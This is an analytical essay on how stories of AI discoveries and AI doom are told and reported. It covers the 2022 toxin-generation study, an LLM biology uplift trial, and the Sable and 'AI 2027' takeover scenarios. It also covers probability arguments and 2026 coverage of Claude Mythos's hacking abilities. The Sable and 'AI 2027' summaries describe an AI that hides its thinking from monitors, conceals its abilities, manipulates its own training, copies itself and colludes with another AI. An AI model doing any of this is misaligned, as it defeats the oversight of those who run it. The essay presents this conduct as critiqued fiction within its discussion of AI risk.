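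Many outlets described the software as the inventor. Slashdot's *AI Suggests 40,000 New Possible Chemical Weapons In Just Six Hours* reposted a report from The Verge, in which a drug-developing AI took less than six hours to "invent 40,000 potentially lethal molecules". Some of the molecules were not new, since the list included known weapons. TheBlaze used similar wording in *An AI designed to find new drugs created 40,000 potential chemical weapons*. *AI designs chemical weapons* dropped the uncertainty and reported "40,000 toxins". Tech Brew's *Drug discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* (2022) had a more careful headline, which implies that somebody does the inverting. However, the article mistakenly called the results bioweapons, which are made from living organisms or their products.

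Other outlets began with the people involved. Hendrix (2022), in *Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons*, named the researchers first but still described the AI as what could make the weapons. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a press release from King's College London, one of the institutions involved, presented the study as a "wake-up call" for companies that use AI to look for drugs.

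Unlike the Facebook reports, these articles usually got the facts right below the headline. Slashdot's report, for example, describes what the AI had invented and then immediately explains that researchers had put it into a "bad actor" mode to show how easily someone could abuse it. The main problem was that headlines with the machine as their subject left out the researchers' decision to look for poisons, which was the whole point of the experiment.

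The researchers' wording had encouraged some of the drama. Hasnain's *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a note on a personal website, quotes their warning that "this is not science fiction" and calls the paper "really ominous". Urbina and colleagues also wrote that they could erase the molecules but "cannot delete the knowledge of how to recreate them". They wanted to alarm other drug companies, and journalists had little reason to tone the paper down.

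*A different shade of grey* (von Csefalvay, 2022) disputed the warning, calling the fear of AI inventing chemical weapons unreasonable, "as if we didn't already have enough of them". This objection is strong when applied to the molecules themselves. A poisoner who can already choose from known substances gains little from thousands of untested ones unless a new one has some advantage, and Urbina and colleagues couldn't show that any did. The objection is weaker against their broader point about dual use. They had found that a company could build such a tool and use it for years without ever considering how somebody might misuse it, which would be worth knowing even if all the new molecules turned out to be harmless.

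### From a design to a weapon

A file of molecular structures cannot poison anyone until somebody makes the molecules in a laboratory. The danger therefore depends partly on how much AI helps people with that work, which the 2022 study did not examine.

The best evidence on this comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone, in four-hour sessions, on tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a common laboratory virus. Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and the leading chatbots, which ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had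 only the internet.

The main test was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference of one person that could easily be chance. The chatbots seemed to help with parts of the work. In the task of keeping human cells alive, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, which falls just short of the usual standard for ruling out chance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days earlier. In most of the tasks, participants with AI got further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

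Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, a moderate hindrance, to 2.62, a considerable help. They did this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

The transcripts show that the chatbots gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong pieces or chemicals for assembling DNA. Beginners may not have known enough to notice these mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably because it is easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it. Over the weeks, the people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

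Specialists had also overestimated the AI. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the people with AI and 12% of those without it would complete the central tasks. Both predictions were much too high. The second was about people working without AI, so the specialists had also underestimated how hard laboratory work is for beginners. The laser joke involves roughly the same mistake, because it goes straight from a discovery to doom.

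But the trial's main result is less reassuring than it seems. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. It tested beginners, whereas a trained scientist would be better at spotting a chatbot's mistakes and asking useful questions. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so their task was easier than a real weapon-maker's. It also used models from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do.

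Newer systems may also help more. Hong and colleagues note that AI models specially trained on genetic data and laboratory protocols have come out since the trial and make significantly fewer errors in analysing DNA sequences, one of the things the chatbots got wrong. Nobody seems to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

The trial doesn't refute the 2022 warning about how easily people could misuse drug-discovery software. Readers who believe the software searched for poisons by itself might reasonably want it switched off, while those who know that two scientists reversed a score are more likely to ask who can get such software and who checks what its users buy afterwards. The title of an Asimov Press essay, *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions*, correctly separates what the software did from what people did, and is hardly longer than the headlines that failed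 to do so.

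## Researchers' own stories of how AI could kill everyone

People who warn about AI also tell machine-discovery stories, and they explain more carefully than the laser joke does how a machine could do harm and why nobody would stop it. In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky described an AI that designs lethal nanotechnology. In April 2025, a group of forecasters published the scenario "AI 2027", and that September Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a book with a long story about an AI named Sable. Humanity dies in both of Yudkowsky's stories and in one of the two endings of "AI 2027". All these writers expect to have got details wrong, so it isn't clear how much the stories should count as reasons to worry.

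### Proteins by post

The nanotechnology scenario appears in *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that a very capable AI would kill everyone. The AI starts with little more than an internet connection:

1. It emails DNA sequences to a company that makes biological molecules to order and gets proteins back.
2. It bribes or persuades somebody, who has no idea that an AI is involved, to mix the proteins in a beaker.
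3. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds machines out of stronger materials.
4. These machines, which Yudkowsky calls "diamondoid bacteria", copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. They spread around the world on high winds and hide in people's blood.
5. On a timer, they kill everyone at once.

Yudkowsky calls the scenario a "lower-bound model", meaning that a mind far better than ours would find a method at least this good. He doesn't predict that events will follow this course. He chose nanotechnology because people had already analysed in some detail what physics allows in that field. He adds that critics used to ask how even a superintelligence could predict the way proteins fold, but that he has heard this less often since the program AlphaFold 2 largely managed it.

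The details matter more when the scenario is called a lower bound than they would in an illustration, because a lower bound holds only if the method would work. If nobody could ever build the diamond machines, a superintelligence might still find another way to kill people, but this example would no longer be a reason to think so.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the physics in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an essay on the website of their 2025 book. Algae are already microscopic, solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day, and every living cell contains ribosomes, which assemble almost any protein from coded instructions. They argue that engineers should be able to improve on these, because evolution can make only small changes that each help by themselves. Evolution also builds mostly with proteins, whose folded shapes are held by forces at least ten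 times weaker than the bonds in diamond. As an example, they cite a 1998 design by the nanotechnology theorist Robert Freitas for an artificial red blood cell that would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume, though they accept that this exact design might not work.

They think a superintelligence could get from algae to such machines quickly because the work is mostly thinking, with a fairly short period of testing. Specialists who have tried to build things at this scale tend to disagree.

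### What chemists and physicists say

The engineer K. Eric Drexler made this kind of nanotechnology famous with *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which he imagined "assemblers" that build almost anything by positioning molecules. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains Drexler's exchange of letters with Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry. Smalley had argued that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to place single atoms and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers and would instead position whole molecules so that they react through ordinary chemistry.

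Smalley answered that pushing two molecules together usually produces a reaction, but not the one you want, just as you can't make a boy and a girl fall in love by pushing them together. Controlling the reaction would take something like an enzyme. The enzymes we know about need water, and chemistry in water can't produce steel or a crystal of silicon. Drexler thought precise positioning could replace the enzyme, but Smalley thought this would work for very few reactions.

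The objection applies to the third step of Yudkowsky's scenario, where proteins have to build something much harder than protein. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that living things already do this when they make bone and wood. But bone and wood form in wet tissue, so they don't show that proteins could start a line of machines made of diamond.

Some researchers did try to take the first steps towards a diamond factory. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a computational physicist, describes their attempt. In the early 2000s, a group almost entirely of theorists planned to have working factories on sale by 2030. Their first task was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface with a tool, then remove the tool and leave the atoms behind. At that scale the tool has to bond to the atoms, so the physicist compares the task to laying bricks with a hand glued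 to each brick. In one of the group's simulations, the better of two tools pulled the atoms off again four times out of five. A later paper by the group claimed that a more advanced simulation worked every time, which the physicist finds hard to believe.

The experiments didn't get far enough to find out. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who joined the project as a sceptic, spent ten months trying to get a clear image of a diamond surface. He got a few blurred pictures, then switched to silicon, which was much easier to work with. Asked about the scenario in *AGI Ruin*, he replied, "We are a long, long, loooong way from the scenario Yudkowsky describes."

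The physicist guesses that such factories are at least 60 years off at the current rate of research, if they are possible at all. Enthusiasts have a poor record of forecasting this technology. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

One reader argued in the comments that the pace of human research is irrelevant, because the question is what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. This reader put the chance of some very powerful nanofactory at about 50%, and of one made of diamond at about 5%, but admitted to making the numbers up. The physicist replied that experiments would slow the machines down, because they would have to either use human laboratories at a human pace or wait years for people to build robotic ones.

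The dispute is largely about how far thinking can replace experiment. AlphaFold is weaker evidence on this than Yudkowsky suggests in his aside, because it learned from a huge archive of protein structures that scientists had measured in laboratories over decades, and no such archive exists for nanofactories.

A middle position is also consistent with the physics. *Nanotechnology* (1995) is an online notebook entry whose author once expected Drexler's machines to transform the world. Its July 2026 update says that molecular technology keeps improving but has turned out wet and messy, more like biology than clockwork. A reader replying to *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* likewise suspects that a superintelligence would find a better route than diamond, possibly synthetic biology. With synthetic biology, the weapon would be an engineered germ, as it is in both stories from 2025.

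### Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation that wants governments to ban further progress in AI. The middle part of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, tells the story of an AI called Sable that takes over the world. The company that built it, Galvanic, sets it to work on hard mathematical problems for sixteen hours, using 200,000 chips at once. A human would need about 14,000 years to think as many thoughts, even if each thought counted as only one word.

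Sable's first discovery is a new way of thinking. Galvanic has trained it not to plan an escape, but it works out so many ideas about how to think that its thoughts are in something like a different language, so the company's alarm doesn't go off. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but holds back because the proof would attract attention. It then manipulates its own training so that its new aims survive in the version that Galvanic sells to the public.

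The blogger Scott Alexander summarises the rest in his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten. Copies of Sable find each other, steal cryptocurrency and rent computers where nobody is watching them. They gather human helpers, including people who believe Sable is their boyfriend. Sable then releases a virus that causes a barely noticeable cold and, a month later, an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Governments give Sable enormous computing power to search for cures, and AI takes over the work of the sick. Eventually Sable becomes superintelligent and no longer needs people. It kills them directly, or they die because its factories give off enough heat to boil the oceans.

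Sable could have designed a virus to kill everyone immediately, but then nobody would have kept its data centres running. Instead, it uses a slower disease to make itself indispensable. People don't switch Sable off because they would lose the cures, which is a better reason than most films give for leaving the machine on.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why did you pick this setup?*, also on the book's website, that they chose the setup because it is "plausible and easy to write". They say that every detail is a chance to be wrong, and that they can no more predict the order of future breakthroughs than next month's weather. They expect the real future to contain strange events that readers of a story would find hard to believe, so they consider their version "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They rest their case on the general arguments in the first part of the book. They also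 deliberately left atom-by-atom manufacturing out of the takeover, because they think humanity would lose even without it. This is a sensible retreat from the "lower bound" of 2022.

Reviewers objected to the story on several grounds. Alexander, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25%, liked the book but not this part of it. Sable suddenly becomes dangerous because a fictional technique makes it much smarter when it runs on more chips. He calls this a deus ex machina, because it produces the sudden jump that MIRI expects and more moderate people doubt. The hacking, the secret copies and the boyfriends each give readers another reason to decide that the story sounds crazy. Alexander suspects that Yudkowsky and Soares are still answering critics from around 2005, who thought nobody would be stupid enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet. The hacking, at least, has sounded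 less far-fetched since the summer of 2026, when AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into another company's servers.

The objection to the invented technique may be less serious than it looks. The video channel AI in Context made a 40-minute version of the story, and its *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains that the video leaves the technique out. In the video, Sable is closer to a scaled-up version of today's chatbots and runs as many separate copies. The plot still works with these changes, although repairing a plot is much easier than showing that events would follow it.

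Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a broader complaint in Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They expected a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to be full of evidence, but found parables, analogies and a whole part about a fictional AI named Sable. Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that nobody can have direct evidence about a machine that doesn't exist yet. But a reader unconvinced by the first part of the book has no reason to be persuaded by the story of Sable.

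Clara Collier, another reviewer, questioned the idea that people would get only one try. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a rebuttal of her review, quotes her as saying that slow or continuous progress would mean "more than one shot at the goal". Yudkowsky thinks we can learn plenty from weaker systems, but that the first one able to kill everybody is a new situation in which a mistake is final. Sable's story assumes he is right, and in it Galvanic never gets a useful warning.

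### "AI 2027"

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote "AI 2027" with several colleagues, including Alexander. In the story, a company called OpenBrain uses its AIs to speed up AI research, so each generation helps to build the next. The staff then find signs that one of the AIs, Agent-4, is working against them. The story has two endings from there. In one, the company slows down and regains control, and in the other, it carries on because China is only months behind.

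In this ending, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The successor is so useful that the government and the economy come to depend on it. It makes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and robots build factories that build more robots. In 2030, when the AIs no longer need people, they release biological weapons that spread quietly through the world's cities, then trigger them with a chemical spray. Drones hunt down the few survivors.

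"AI 2027" describes the killing in only a few sentences. The discoveries that matter come years earlier and are all about how to make better AI, and the AIs have already won by the time they turn to weapons. This makes the story closer to I. J. Good's argument about machines that design machines than to the laser joke.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues claimed more for the details of their scenario than Yudkowsky and Soares did for those of the Sable story. They said the scenario was their best guess at the time of writing, based it on trends and war games, and published separate forecasts to support it. To their credit, other people can therefore check whether they were wrong. Alexander, who is not a neutral judge of his own project, thinks the result is the better story because it is boring. The AI goes wrong gradually, and people hand it control because doing so makes economic sense. He wanted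 "eerily normal" science fiction in the manner of *The Martian*.

In July 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, doubted the scenario's catastrophic ending. He pointed out that the AIs' destructive power grows enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argued that a world that can cure most diseases should also be good at filtering air and detecting new germs. One possible answer is that the hostile AI would by then be running the laboratories that develop those defences. That answer works only if people have no other capable AIs to turn to, which is one of the main points the two sides disagree on.

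### Fictional evidence

In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky warned against arguing from stories, which he called the fallacy of generalising from fictional evidence. He was annoyed by people who brought up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* whenever somebody mentioned AI. A writer made up the events in a film, so they aren't a sample of anything. A forecaster can give one outcome a 60% chance and another 40%, but a novelist has to pick one and describe it. Admitting that a story is fiction doesn't undo its effect, because people tend to start from the example they have in mind and adjust too little.

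Yudkowsky and Soares present the Sable story as an illustration of arguments they make elsewhere, so it would be unfair to call it a simple case of this fallacy. But the essay suggests that the disclaimer won't work very well. Yudkowsky and Soares write that some people find the danger "feels a lot more real" once they have imagined a particular path to ruin, a feeling that isn't evidence by Yudkowsky's 2007 reasoning.

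In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom warned that "good-story bias" leads us to overestimate the probability of futures that would make a good plot. He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct, without warning and without being replaced. He thought this might be much more probable than heroes defeating an army of robots, though not entertaining to watch.

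Our taste for good stories makes some frightening scenarios seem less likely than they are. *AGI Ruin* describes a scenario that ends with everybody falling over dead in the same second. That makes a poor story, so our taste gives us no reason to overestimate how likely it is. Sable's story is much more entertaining and deserves more suspicion for that reason.

The best evidence that detail misleads people comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who described the *conjunction fallacy* in 1983. Two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. In symbols,

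P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

Tversky and Kahneman told students about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. In one version of the test, 85% of 142 students chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

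Some psychologists think the students weren't as foolish as this makes them look, because a reasonable person might take "bank teller" to mean one who isn't a feminist. That objection is harder to make against another of the experiments. At a conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about the following year. Some estimated the chance that America and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for the break alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the version with the invasion, which gave a reason for the break. Each forecaster saw only one version, so the wording of the other can't have confused anyone.

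Similarly, an AI takeover that starts with giving people cancer can't be more probable than an AI takeover by any means. *For FAI*, a forum post, makes this complaint about nanotechnology, calling it one of the "burdensome details" that make a future sound more plausible while making it less likely. The phrase comes from Yudkowsky himself, in another essay of 2007. But careless sceptics can overlook the same rule. Moriarty's trouble with diamond makes one route less likely, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence could defeat us in some other way.

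### Five steps or ten routes

Sceptics often turn this into arithmetic. Suppose that disaster requires five things: somebody builds a superintelligence, it is misaligned, nobody notices in time, it finds a way to overpower us, and people fail to stop it. If each has a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

or 17%. A story in which every step seems likely can therefore be unlikely as a whole. The result is very sensitive to the guesses, though. With 90% at each step it is 59%, and with 50% it is 3%. And 17% would still be an appalling chance of extinction.

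Treating the steps in these stories as independent can easily lead to a wrong estimate. An AI clever enough to overpower humanity is probably clever enough to hide its intentions, so anyone who grants one step should raise their estimate for the other. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and got about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination, and although one surprise doesn't prove that a forecast was wrong, a candidate who has survived three stages has shown that he is stronger than the forecaster thought. The forecaster should then give him more than a 50% chance at each later stage.

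Alexander considers it reasonable to object that these stories depend on a chain of assumptions, but he thinks it is hard to give the assumptions honest probabilities and get less than a 5–10% chance of the full nightmare within ten years. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reject the objection outright in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of sceptics' arguments. They reply that AI is already harmful and that the right machine in the wrong hands would be a disaster. That is true, but the objection was about extinction, not harm in general.

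The stronger reply is that the story stands for many routes to the same place. Suppose there are ten, each with only a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, and that they are independent, so that the failure of one tells you nothing about the others. The chance that all ten fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%. The chance that at least one succeeds is then

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

Showing that Sable's virus couldn't work would remove one route and lower the total only to 37%. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares aren't much troubled by objections to particular details.

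But the routes aren't independent. A virus, a robot army and a swarm of nanomachines all require somebody to build a hostile superintelligence first. If nobody does, all ten routes fail. The table shows what happens when the routes share this condition but are otherwise independent. Each route has a 5% chance in every row.

| Chance that a hostile superintelligence exists | Chance that each route works if it does | Chance of catastrophe by at least one of ten routes |
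|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 40% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |
| 20% | 25% | 19% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 5% | 100% | 5% |

The total cannot be higher than the figure in the first column. Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of a hostile superintelligence should put the chance of this catastrophe at 5% or less, even if novelists can imagine many ways it could kill people.

The other weak point is the 5% itself, which is a guess because there are no past superintelligences from which to estimate a success rate. If each of ten independent routes has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. If each has a 10% chance, the total is 65%. An author can also raise the total by splitting one route into two and giving each half the full 5%. The guesses are probably too high if the author makes them after imagining each route in detail, for the reason Tversky and Kahneman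 found.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book is mostly about why an AI would end up misaligned, which bears on the first column. They address the second column in *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, which considers a world that has secured its computer networks and the companies that make DNA. They argue that a superintelligence could still start a religion, buy robots for a secret laboratory, or do something nobody has thought of. This is a fairly good argument that a hostile superintelligence would find some way to kill everyone, and many critics might accept it. But it doesn't show that we will build a superintelligence or that it will be hostile. Those claims rest on the general arguments, about which Alexander and MIRI disagree widely even though both are worried.

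### The trouble with giving an example

Even if their general arguments are sufficient, researchers who warn that AI could kill everyone have a reason to include stories of how it might happen. Without an example, they are asking people to fear a machine that kills everyone in some way the researchers can't describe, which sounds like an empty threat. But when they give an example, it sounds like science fiction, and critics attack it.

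Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who takes AI risk seriously, has used the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" as an example of how unreal the subject can feel. Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, cited it as a reason to dismiss AI risk and called it "patently ridiculous". As *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* points out, the phrase sounds like an established scientific term, but anyone who looks it up finds only Yudkowsky and people quoting him. In the comments under that post, one reader had started saying "covalently bonded" bacteria instead, and the author replied that all bacteria are full of covalent bonds. Another reader suggested "Some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", which the author much preferred because it claims no more than anyone knows, though few sceptics would find it frightening.

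In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler calculated what would happen if a machine in a bottle of chemicals could copy itself in a thousand seconds. After ten hours there would be more than 68 billion copies, and within two days they would outweigh the earth, "if the bottle of chemicals hadn't run dry long before". Elsewhere in the book, in two paragraphs and a note, he warned that tough, self-copying machines might escape and reduce the living world to dust, a danger he called "gray goo". He chose the name to show that something could wipe out life and still be less interesting than a weed.

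It soon became the best-known thing about nanotechnology. A popular science magazine picked it up within months, and in 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a novel about a murderous swarm of tiny machines. The next year, Smalley visited schools near Houston and read thirty of the best student essays on the theme "Why I Am a Nanogeek". Nearly half assumed that self-copying nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler in the last of the letters that Baum published. Smalley was a committed opponent and read only thirty essays, so this is weak evidence, but it does suggest how widely the image had spread.

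Earlier in the exchange, Drexler had written that he had always treated the dangers as a reason to do the research, and that trying to calm people by falsely claiming the dangers were impossible would backfire. But by 2004 he was arguing that nobody needed to build free-roaming machines that copy themselves, because fixed factories would be simpler and more efficient. He told the journal *Nature*, "I wish I had never used the term 'gray goo'", and blamed the term for fears that had got in the way of ordinary research.

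The damage to the field as a whole is easy to exaggerate. In December 2003, two days after the date of the issue that printed the letters, President George W. Bush signed a law authorising about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research. Little of the money went to Drexler's kind of nanotechnology, which many scientists by then associated with the goo. The image probably did more harm to Drexler, who had invented it, than to the chemists who complained about it.

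## The real discoveries of 2026 and how they were reported

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Anyone can compare the coverage of both events with the records. Alarmed writers often exaggerated what Mythos could do, and some sceptics concluded too quickly that little had changed.

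### What Mythos Preview found

Most large programs contain mistakes, and the serious ones let an attacker crash a computer or take it over. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three examples of flaws the model found. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in video software was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

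People chose the task, but Anthropic said the model had found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance. "An AI found it" is therefore a fairer description of these flaws than of the 40,000 molecules in 2022, which nobody had made or tested. The maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux could check the flaws in their software, and had fixed them by the time of the announcement.

Anthropic limited access to the model because a flaw that nobody else knows about is valuable both to an owner who wants to repair it and to a criminal who wants to exploit it. The company gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would have to pay. It expected other developers to have similar models soon and wanted defenders to get a head start. It also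 said it hoped to release models of this class once it had safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs.

### Three successes in ten attempts

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, provided the first substantial outside evidence in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It tested the model on a simulated company network it had built, called "The Last Ones". An attacker has to complete 32 steps to take over the whole network, and the institute thinks this would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to do it, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

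The test was easier than a real attack. The institute told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and the test did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, which included industrial equipment.

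Some of these limits did not last long. In May, the AI Security Institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first in 3 of 10, the same score that had made news a month earlier. This result supports Anthropic's prediction that the ability would spread, but it also means Mythos was less exceptional than much of the coverage suggested.

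Two trade publications wrote very different headlines about the April results. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* puts "unprecedented" in quotation marks, though the word does not appear in the institute's post. The word is defensible for the first model to finish a test, but readers would naturally take it as the institute's own judgement. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* includes both the capabilities and the limits in a headline of about the same length.

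### "Holy cow!"

The *New York Times* columnist Thomas Friedman interrupted his writing about the war with Iran to warn about Mythos. In *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*, Friedman (2026) wrote "Holy cow!" and concluded that superintelligent AI was arriving early, "at least in this area". He imagined a child coming home from school to tell his mother that he and his friends had taken down the power grid. He insisted he wasn't exaggerating, and called on America and China to cooperate as the nuclear powers had done.

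Other writers went beyond Anthropic's claim that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws. The podcaster Rob Wiblin (2026), in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, described the model as better at breaking into computers "than any human alive". In *Wipe out a 'civilization'?*, the *Los Angeles Times* columnist Anita Chabria wrote that it could hack just about any system, however secure, within days or even hours, which was much more than the institute's test could show. The campaign group PauseAI called its article *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet*.

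The government also took the announcement seriously. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of major banks to make sure they were preparing for Mythos and similar models. The meeting took place on the day of the announcement, so the newspaper columns that followed cannot have caused it. Technologists had told Friedman that companies had already been discussing the model privately with the Trump administration.

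### "We were played"

The best-known sceptic was Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies. In April, he argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the tests were run without protections that real systems use, that freely available models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only somewhat better than its predecessors. He felt that "we were played", but still thought the demonstration showed that governments and companies needed to prepare.

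In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found that people who had read Friedman thought the ability to find flaws had appeared from nowhere. Anthropic had already said that Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws, which usefully corrects the impression of a machine that suddenly discovers something deadly.

His evidence that Mythos was only a small improvement is weaker. He cited two reports of small, cheap models apparently finding some of the same flaws. A reader pointed out in the comments that both reports described one experiment, by the security company Aisle. Aisle had shown the models the piece of code containing the flaw, often with a hint about what to look for. That is much easier than having to find the right piece of code among thousands.

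Newport also compared scores on a standard test of cybersecurity skill, where Mythos got 83.1% and Opus 4.6 got 66.6%. He called this solid incremental progress. But the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, which sounds more impressive. Neither comparison measures how much more damage an attacker could do with Mythos.

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Mythos could succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and possibly on longer ones. METR's graph of the result caused panic on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in May, Marcus pointed out that succeeding half the time is a low standard for work anyone has to rely on, that the graph covered only software, and that Mythos was close to the existing trend on a broader measure.

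These are strong objections to Friedman's remark about superintelligence. They do less to settle whether Mythos is dangerous in the hands of a criminal, who can tolerate many failures. If each attempt has a 30% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is

1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83

or 83%. A real network's defenders might notice the first failure and block the rest, so this is far from a forecast. It does show why a success rate that would be useless in an accounts department could be quite good enough for a burglar.

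### Finding flaws is easier than fixing them

By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to the six-week update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. This comparison is better evidence of a large improvement than the test scores, although it involves two different versions of the browser.

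Anthropic had also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Mythos estimated that 6,202 of its findings there were serious. Outside security firms, and occasionally Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real, though only 62.4% were both real and serious. The company had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

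In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but complained that almost none had led to a fix and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. He also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. One of his readers pointed out that he could hardly be sure of this without the data Anthropic was withholding.

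Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, checked the public record about five months after the launch. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 202 repairs out of 26,153 findings, although Anthropic's dashboard showed 421. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% as serious. Garrity nevertheless considers AI tools extremely useful for this work.

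The headline number from April is therefore probably much too high, but thousands of the flaws are real. The alarmed coverage made a bigger error by assuming, as the laser joke does, that discovery leads straight to disaster. The discoveries mostly led to a backlog of repairs. This is only partly reassuring, because an attacker with a similar model can find the same flaws before they are repaired. *Against credulous AI hype*, a forum post criticising Wiblin, argues more hopefully that people with better tools for finding flaws should also be better at keeping new AI models under control. That may be right in the long run, provided the people doing the repairs can keep up.

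### The break-in at Hugging Face

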